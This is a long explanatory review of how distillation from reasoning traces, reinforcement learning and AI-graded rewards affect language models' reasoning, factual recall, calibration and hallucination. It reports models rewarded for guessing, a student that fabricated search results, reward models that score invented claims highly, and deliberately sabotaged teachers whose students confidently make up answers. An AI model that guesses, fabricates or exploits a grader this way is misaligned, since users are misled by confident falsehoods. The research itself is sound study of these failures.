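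A model can also learn to refuse questions on subjects it knows little about. The Curious Case study warns that a model with less information about people of a certain gender or race could learn to refuse requests for their biographies more often. If a model knows nothing about a subject, self-training might eliminate its false statements on that subject by making it refuse every question.

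## Students trained on stronger models' reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, a kind of model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Other developers soon began training students on traces like these. The students improved at mathematics and programming far more than the 2023 copies of ChatGPT had, but most of the students later tested on factual recall had become somewhat worse at it.

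### Collecting and filtering the traces

A trace published by the Chinese company DeepSeek shows what these students copy. The problem asks for the whole number $n$ that makes a certain minimum value, $S_n$, a whole number too. The teacher works out that $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, remarks that this seems too simple, and goes back over its steps. It then writes $m$ for $S_n$ and factorises:

$$(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$$

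The two factors are either 17 and 17, which would make $n$ zero, or 1 and 289, which give $m = 145$ and $n = 12$. The teacher rejects the first pair and confirms that $12^4 + 289 = 145^2$ before answering.

A stronger model's reasoning trace can include doubts, dead ends and a final check, which a polished solution would leave out. Supervised fine-tuning on the trace makes the student more likely to produce all of these, so it can learn when to check its work as well as how to solve the problem.

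*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made its training data. The company first used reinforcement learning to train V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning. An intermediate version of the resulting model, R1, then wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only those with a correct final answer. It also removed solutions that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages.

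This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more for tasks such as writing, translation and answering factual questions, some of them reused from the training data of its chat model, V3. The full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest dataset in Gudibande and colleagues' study of ChatGPT imitation. Generating it took about 5,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000.

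Filtering reasoning traces by their final answer keeps those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a teacher solves an easy problem with sound reasoning in 60% of attempts and reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in another 5%. After filtering, 1 in 13 of the remaining traces is faulty. For a hard problem, the figures might be 4% and 2%, which would make 1 in 3 of the remaining traces faulty. The filter is therefore less effective on hard problems, where the student has the most to learn.

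### DeepSeek's distilled students

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six students, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The table compares five of the students with their teacher and with GPT-4o, a leading 2024 OpenAI model that did not write long traces.

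| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
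| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. The two largest students came within about 10 points of R1 on every test.

These scores don't show how much of the students' ability came from R1, because the base models already had considerable mathematical ability. In a second, more informative experiment, DeepSeek gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems instead of training it on R1's traces.

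| Training of the same base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Both versions share a base model, so the gap can't come from what Qwen learned in pretraining. On AIME, the gap is almost 8 of the 30 problems. This is the strongest evidence that a teacher can pass on problem-solving ability, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that copying transfers only style.

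The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which has to be trained before there are any traces to copy. Training R1 and its predecessor took about 147,000 hours of chip time, in addition to the compute used for V3-Base. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

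### How few traces are enough

Other groups got large gains from far less data. In late 2024, before R1 appeared, a university team trying to replicate o1 prompted o1 to write out long solutions and fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of them. The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview, an early version of o1. A one-problem difference is well within chance, so the result shows only that the student matched o1-preview on this test.

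Two projects from early 2025 used even fewer examples to train the instruction-tuned version of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. The s1 project used 1,000 selected problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and LIMO used 817 examples. Each student solved about 57% of the AIME 2024 problems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training a base model on 920 examples was enough to beat reinforcement learning on the same model.

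So few examples can't contain much of the mathematics in the tests. They more likely taught the students to use mathematics they had already learned, by trying several approaches and checking the results. In line with this, the distilled model's outputs in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* contained far more logical connectives than those of the model trained with reinforcement learning, and more often included several approaches to a problem or comments on the progress made so far.

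More data still helps. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored about 15 points higher on AIME than s1 or LIMO, although the starting models and test settings were not identical. Some gains credited to small datasets also depend on earlier training. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports unusually large gains from a small dataset, but it started with the same DeepSeek student, which had already been trained on 800,000 examples.

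### Students that learn little from strong reasoners

Small students don't reliably benefit from training on stronger models' reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which some small students learned better from short solutions than from long ones, and some got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of data with long solutions. The strongest teacher is not always the best one, which fits Yuan and colleagues' results.

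A likely reason is that a long trace helps only a student that can carry out most of the steps and recognise when one has gone wrong. A weaker student may copy the words of a check without detecting any errors. DeepSeek saw something similar when it applied reinforcement learning directly to a 7-billion-parameter model and another small one. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

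Factors other than size also affect whether a student can learn from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did learn from them, perhaps because it saw so many. The company also applied reinforcement learning to a different 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Developers have tried to help weaker students by mixing long and short solutions or by gradually increasing length and difficulty.

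Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *RLKD*, fault supervised fine-tuning for teaching a student one path through a problem instead of how to choose a path. At each step the teacher chooses which part of the problem to tackle next, but the student sees only that choice and not the alternatives. Xu and colleagues also cite a study showing that a student can reach correct answers while many of its intermediate steps are wrong. In that study, though, training on 17,000 traces brought a 32-billion-parameter student close to o1-preview's performance, so learning from single paths still produced large gains.

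### New abilities or better use of old ones

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether these methods give a model new abilities or only make it better at using those it has. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in a single attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail a normal test, but it has a 99% chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning makes it much better at one problem and unable to solve another:

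| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

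Some of those solutions could have been lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest questions each model solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions on grade-school problems and 5 of 6 on AIME, so luck explains little of the result, at least for the questions they checked.

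The distilled student, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model even at large $k$, and Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) accepts that distillation extends what a student can do but attributes this to new knowledge. The researchers compared a base model with two distilled students, DeepSeek's and one they trained themselves. They trained theirs only on the teacher's solutions to problems the base model could sometimes solve by itself, which was meant to pass on reasoning patterns without new knowledge. Their student improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones, much as a model does under reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek's student also learned from a different dataset, so the comparison can't show that new knowledge alone explains the difference between the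 two students.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a central benefit of long traces is the structure of the reasoning. Its evidence comes from training students on flawed traces. A wrong number early in a trace usually makes the final answer wrong, but the trace can still show how to break up a problem and follow a long argument through. The paper uses "facts" to mean things like the details of a problem and the results of calculations, more than facts about the world.

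The two positions are compatible if they apply to different problems. Copied reasoning patterns could account for most of the gain on problems the student sometimes solved before training, while problems it could never solve may require knowledge from the teacher. This would also explain why s1 and LIMO needed so few examples.

More papers have since disputed Yue and colleagues' conclusion about reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model when the problems are chosen according to what the model can already solve. It also cites studies that reached similar conclusions after training for longer, or after scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. The 2025 result is therefore better evidence about the training methods of the time than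 about reinforcement learning in general.

The dispute also matters less to the model's users than the word "ability" suggests. A correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts is useful in programming, where tests can identify it, but is of little use to someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer.

### Three ways to train a reasoning model

The tests so far measure problem solving rather than factual recall. The o1 replication team also checked a sister model for factual accuracy. After learning to write long traces, the model scored 62.7 on a Chinese factuality test, down from 69.1. It sometimes made up search results, writing as if it had looked for information. But it also became slightly less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to go along with a user's false claims.

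Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested twelve reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and compared each with a related model that did not write long reasoning traces. Some of the reasoning models had been trained only by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, some only by reinforcement learning, and some by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

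| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA (% correct) | TriviaQA (% correct) | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 | +3.5 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Itself, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 | +2.5 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 | +1.7 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 | +1.7 |
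| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 | −16.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero (7B) | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 | −9.8 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 | −4.7 |
| Copied traces alone | R1 student, Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | −2.8 |
| | R1 student, Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | −1.7 |
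| | R1 student, Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | −9.6 |
| | R1 student, Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | −2.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Its base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | −0.4 |

Average accuracy fell in all five distilled models, from 35.2% to 25.6% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama student but hardly at all in Qwen3-14B. Two of the five improved on TriviaQA. The losses were much larger for two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning alone. All four models trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning improved.

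Yao and colleagues conclude that copying reasoning traces or using reinforcement learning alone makes a model hallucinate more, but that combining them usually makes it hallucinate less. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

The comparisons for the combined method are the weakest. Qwen3-32B is a single model that can answer with or without a trace, so the difference between its two scores measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of the training. Yao and colleagues compared GLM-4-Z1-9B and DeepSeek-R1 with chat models because they had no access to the base models. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, or about 26 questions. Its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA, which has many more questions, is more convincing.

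The prompts may have put some reasoning models at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues gave every model three worked examples to help the base models answer in the right format. DeepSeek reports that such examples consistently lower R1's performance. If R1's students share this weakness, part of their apparent loss of knowledge came from the examples.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama student's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 5 points, its number of wrong answers could in principle have fallen too, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, or the whole drop could have come from new wrong answers. Yao and colleagues' scores support a claim about recall but not one about hallucination, which would require a count of wrong answers.

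### Loops, mismatched answers and lost calibration

Yao and colleagues also had another model check the wrong answers for two kinds of failure. One was flaw repetition, in which the model being tested repeatedly restates the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. For example, when asked for a line of dialogue from the series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated one invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer.

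In a think-answer mismatch, a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning trace. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one of R1's students settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but then answered "Fred Hager". The answer key accepted Keppard, although Jelly Roll Morton founded the band.

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition (SimpleQA / TriviaQA) | Mismatch (SimpleQA / TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
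| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | Copied traces alone | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

The figures are shares of each model's wrong answers. Mismatches were rare in the distilled student, so repetition is the more important failure after copying. But the first model is more than four times the size of the other two, and small models may get stuck in loops more often however they are trained. (The accompanying text names the 32-billion-parameter student instead, in which case the size difference would apply only to DeepMath-Zero.)

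The two failures also leave many of the errors unexplained. DeepMath-Zero answered 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, 20.1 points more than its base model. If the shares in the table hold for all of its wrong answers, repetition and mismatches occurred on about 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, more than a third of the increase must have had another cause. A model that loops until it runs out of space is also marked wrong, though it hasn't necessarily given the user a false answer.

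To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each model every question 10 times. They took its most common answer and treated the share of attempts that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $b$ is a group of questions with similar confidence, $n_b$ is the number in that group, and $N$ is the total number of questions. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

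| Model | Training | Comparison model's error | Reasoning model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Copied traces alone | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | Copied traces alone | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Qwen3-14B is the most worrying case because it lost almost no accuracy, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 11 to 18 points, so repeated sampling would be a worse guide to which of its answers to trust. The R1 student changed much less, so copying traces does not always have a large effect on calibration.

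Yao and colleagues also report that the distilled models and those trained with reinforcement learning alone lost information about their own uncertainty from their internal states. But nine of the ten accuracy figures they give for this test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so the test adds little to the other evidence.

### What may cause the loss of facts

One possible cause is forgetting, since adding a specialised skill can damage earlier knowledge. Yao and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because how much a model's parameters changed did not predict how much accuracy it lost. The parameters of GLM-4-Z1-32B changed almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet it gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. This doesn't rule out the interference that Kaplan and colleagues described, which depends on how closely new facts resemble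 old ones.

Such interference may have affected R1's students. Their 800,000 training examples included factual questions as well as mathematics, and a model with 671 billion parameters has learned many facts that one with 8 billion has not. Goldberg and Schulman expected copying to teach a student to guess in this situation. No one has tested this explanation by retraining the students without the factual questions.

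DeepSeek's own measurements help separate the effects of the two kinds of training because they cover a single family of models built on V3-Base.

| Version | Most recent training | SimpleQA (% correct) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining | 20.1 | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 30.3 | 77.9% |
| R1, first checkpoint | Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of traces | 17.8 | 59.0% |
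| R1, second checkpoint | Reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 74.0% |
| R1, third checkpoint | Supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 24.9 | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning | 30.1 | 79.8% |

Both checkpoints taken right after supervised fine-tuning recalled fewer facts than the versions taken right after reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning, scored 10 points higher on factual recall than its base model. Better formatting can't explain the whole gain, since the chat model V3 scored only 24.9.

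R1-Zero's result therefore contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning alone always harms factual recall. Yao and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had seen small models fall into repetition under this kind of training. A very large model has stored more facts, and a longer trace may give it more chances to recall them. Still, these scores count only correct answers, so some of the gain could come from guessing more often. R1 also scored lower than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA (63.7% against 68.0%).

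R1 looks less truthful on other tests. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared R1, four of its students and another reasoning model with non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models gave markedly more false answers or judgements on TruthfulQA and two similar tests. The TruthfulQA result can't be explained by the reasoning models declining to answer more often, because that test counts declining as truthful.

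R1 could improve on SimpleQA and decline on these tests because recalling an obscure name is a different task from resisting a popular myth. In one of the tests, HaluEval, the model chooses between two given answers and doesn't have to recall anything. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. They suspect that such steps persist because training rewards only the final answer. But they selected questions that R1 got wrong, so the sample can't show how often its reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

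False steps can also become more common while final answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a student trained on a stronger model's medical reasoning. After training, the student answered more questions correctly, but the share of steps containing a factual error rose by 16 to 20 percentage points in most kinds of reasoning step, and by more in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis. The number of steps hardly changed, so the student did not make more errors simply by writing more. The model that judged the steps could see the correct answers, which might have made it harsher on reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but this bias should have favoured the trained student because it gave fewer wrong answers.

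## Reinforcement learning with another model as grader or teacher

Goldberg and Schulman preferred reinforcement learning for questions that a model has to answer from memory, because it can penalise the model's own wrong guesses and reward it for abstaining. This depends on the reward, however, and the most common kind gives no credit for abstaining.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the student has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns it on average

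$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when $p + cp > c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Average score for a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Kalai and colleagues use the formula in the other direction. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, a test should deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. (Their own example gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

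The first row shows the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about tests, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward.

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a student model responds to a question eight times, with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions.

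| Answer | Number | Score relative to average, wrong answers cost 0 | Score relative to average, wrong answers cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.875 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.125 | +0.375 |

Without a penalty for false answers, one lucky guess raises the average reward, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. With a penalty of 1 point, training encourages abstention. If the student had got no answers right, all eight responses would have earned 0 without the penalty, and the reward would have had no effect. Training without a penalty therefore encourages guessing through the questions the student sometimes gets right.

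The best penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the model is for, since errors do more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question, so that one model can learn to be cautious or bold as the user asks. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing error rates at different thresholds. The reward can teach a model to act on its uncertainty, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge, and the model still needs some idea of how likely it is to be right.

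### A model that grades the answers

Reinforcement learning needs far more graded answers than people can supply, so developers can use a model as the grader, a method called AI feedback. The student model writes several answers to a prompt, and the grader scores each one or picks the better of two. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the updated student then writes new ones. When the grader is slow or expensive, developers often have it grade a limited set of answers and train a separate reward model to predict its grades.

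Although AI feedback is widely used, there is relatively little direct evidence about how it affects honesty. Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A grader can easily recognise these errors because so much has been written about them. Errors about obscure facts are harder to recognise, and a grader that misses an error will reward it. The Vicuna team found that GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Tian and colleagues had better results when a fact-checking model compared each claim with Wikipedia.

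Kang and colleagues studied what happens when the reward model lacks the knowledge to judge a claim. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries, awarding 2 points for each true claim and deducting 3 for each false one. An automatic checker could count the claims but was too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so they trained reward models, also versions of Llama 2, to predict its scores.

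The first reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which has more factual knowledge than Llama 2. Many of those texts contained true claims that could not be checked against Llama 2's knowledge. The reward model could only learn from them that unfamiliar claims tend to score well, and it then greatly overestimated the scores of texts on obscure subjects. The student could therefore get a high reward by making things up.

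To fix this, Kang and colleagues trained a second reward model on texts that Llama 2 had written. When Llama 2 writes about something it doesn't know, most of what it writes is false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Kang and colleagues call it "conservative". When it misjudges such a claim, it usually scores a true statement too low, which leads the student to leave out some detail but doesn't encourage it to invent any.

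| Student's training | Biographies: share of claims true | Biographies: average points per claim | Plots: share of claims true | Plots: average points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | −0.65 | 45% | −0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | −0.35 | 54% | −0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | +0.20 | 80% | +1.00 |

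The points are rough estimates calculated from the shares. The student trained with the first reward model would have scored better by writing nothing, under the reward which that model was supposed to predict. The two reinforcement learning students wrote similar numbers of true claims, so the second improved mostly by leaving out false claims. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog and his owner. The student with the conservative reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

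Unlike the standard reward model, the conservative one learned from texts much like those it later graded. That would make any grader more accurate and could explain part of the gain. The same automatic checker produced both the training scores and the final results, so the student may have learned some of the checker's quirks. Even so, the standard reward model's inflated scores for obscure subjects are what the explanation predicts. As in FLAME, better-informed text made the outcome worse, here through its effect on the grader.

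### On-policy distillation and the reverse divergence

A single mark for a whole biography doesn't tell the student which words to change. On-policy distillation gives it a score for every token. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to the next token. Training usually reduces the reverse divergence between the two:

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

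Here $y$ is the student's answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$ at position $t$. Ordinary distillation reduces the forward divergence, in which the two models change places:

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Forward KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to something the teacher would write. Training the student to copy finished text is an extreme case of this. Reverse KL divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so it mostly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not.

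Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how strongly each version changes the student's raw score for a token. A training step pushes the score up in proportion to

$$\text{forward: } p_T(v) - p_S(v) \qquad \text{reverse: } p_S(v)\left[D - \log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

where $D$ is the reverse divergence at that position. Take the scientist born in Turin again, and treat each possible answer as one token. The teacher knows the answer. The student doesn't, but it says so about 30% of the time.

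| Answer | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | 0.90 | 0.001 | +0.90 | +0.01 |
| Milan | 0.06 | 0.400 | −0.34 | +0.22 |
| Rome | 0.03 | 0.300 | −0.27 | +0.05 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.299 | −0.29 | −0.28 |

The forward version teaches the student the fact. The reverse version raises the probability of "Turin" only about a hundredth as strongly, because the student almost never outputs it. At first, the reverse version mainly takes probability away from "I don't know" and gives most of it to "Milan", which is wrong. It does this because a teacher that has learned the answer gives "I don't know" even less probability than a wrong city. Both versions are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so enough training with the reverse version could in principle still teach the student to answer "Turin".

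If real training behaves like this example, on-policy distillation from a better-informed teacher could discourage the student from abstaining, even though the student writes all the text. The main experiments on the method measured accuracy, forgetting or stated confidence, but not how often the student abstained.

### Skills without facts

Two methods from 2023, GKD and MiniLLM, introduced on-policy distillation to language models, and developers such as Alibaba's Qwen team now use it to train small reasoning models. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reviews a dispute about what students gain from it. The Qwen3 developers found that on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems their model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. In other studies, the undistilled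 model caught up when it had enough attempts. One study matched the gains without a teacher by suppressing tokens that the student gave a low probability.

Tang and Yang separated facts from skills by inventing both. Each of their 25 "facts" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise it. The student learned 20 of the tables and practised chaining them, using the result of each step in the next. Two copies of the student then became the teachers. One learned the other five tables, and the other learned to solve branching problems, in which a model has to work out separate parts, remember the results and combine them later.

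After on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence, students solved 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had never seen, averaged over four models. With a control teacher that had nothing new to teach, they solved 0.7%. The new facts hardly transferred. Students answered 13.1% of single questions about the new tables correctly, and 0.5% of problems that needed a new table at every step. On these problems, one student that Tang and Yang examined laid out every step in the right format but filled in the wrong numbers, a failure much like that of the 2023 copies of ChatGPT.

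Switching to the forward divergence raised accuracy on single questions about the new tables from 11% to 54% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 33% to 94% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference. The Qwen student also learned to branch about equally well with either divergence. So the reverse divergence causes the failure to learn facts, and the paper's title is too broad if read as a claim about all on-policy distillation.

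They then ran a more realistic test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, again using the reverse divergence. The test used 809 questions about events in 2026 and 201 competition problems.

| Model | Recent facts (% correct) | Competition mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| Teacher trained on the facts | 84.6 | 13.9 |
| Teacher trained on mathematics | 12.2 | 43.8 |
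| Student after the facts teacher | 9.6 | 19.4 |
| Student after the mathematics teacher | 10.8 | 23.9 |

The student learned no new facts, even though it practised on the test questions themselves with a teacher that knew most of the answers. The student solved 13 more mathematics problems after training with the mathematics teacher, but this result is weaker than it looks, because it also solved 4 more after training with the facts teacher, which was worse at mathematics than the student. Tang and Yang didn't try the forward divergence on these questions, so its advantage for real facts is untested here.

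Failing to learn the teacher's facts may even be an advantage for honesty. Much of the damage Kaplan and colleagues describe came from learning new facts that interfered with old ones, and a student that learns no new facts should avoid that damage.

### Forgetting

Researchers have often credited on-policy training with preserving what a model already knows. *OPDArena* (2026) describes earlier work that links how little models forget during reinforcement learning to how little it changes their probabilities on the new task. But comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually change the reward, the loss and the training settings as well as the source of the training text.

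Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They separately varied which model wrote the training text, whether the divergence was forward or reverse, and which of two learning rates they used. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. With the forward divergence, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every condition. With the reverse divergence, it ranged from 35% to 72%.

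Seven unrelated tasks measured how much the students forgot. At the lower learning rate, average scores changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher one, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and the source of the training text made little difference. A developer worried about forgetting could therefore lower the learning rate before switching to on-policy training, which needs fresh text from the student throughout.

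Students that trained on their own (on-policy) text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, although this lead did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. Combined with the reverse divergence, on-policy text also made students pick up less of the teacher's style. That could matter for honesty if the style includes unwarranted confidence, but Piskorz and colleagues tested reasoning tasks, not recall from memory.

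### When the teacher is wrong or too sure

Using the token scores also assumes that the teacher can recognise good text written by the student. *Distillation Traps and Guards* tested this by comparing the teacher's scores for right and wrong answers that a student had written to the same question. Depending on the test and the models, the scores favoured the wrong answer for between 22% and 66% of questions. The 66% came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on graduate-level questions. A related 8-billion-parameter model favoured the wrong answer 60% of the time on the same test, but larger teachers were not reliably worse or better overall. The measure adds up the disagreement over all tokens, so some wrong answers may have scored better only because they were shorter.

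The students that confidently made up answers to factual questions they had previously got right come from the same study. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the teachers hard to copy, rewarding them for solving tasks while writing text that a small model would find unlikely. One Qwen teacher still answered 68% of a set of hard academic questions correctly, but its student's accuracy fell from 30% to 12%. The researchers attributed the made-up answers to the teachers' overconfidence but did not measure that overconfidence. The results are therefore better evidence of what a sabotaged teacher can do than of what students normally learn from their teachers.

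Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured confidence directly in a form of self-distillation. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a worked solution. This help makes the teacher nearly certain of its answer. The student learns to sound equally certain, even though it won't have that help when people use it.

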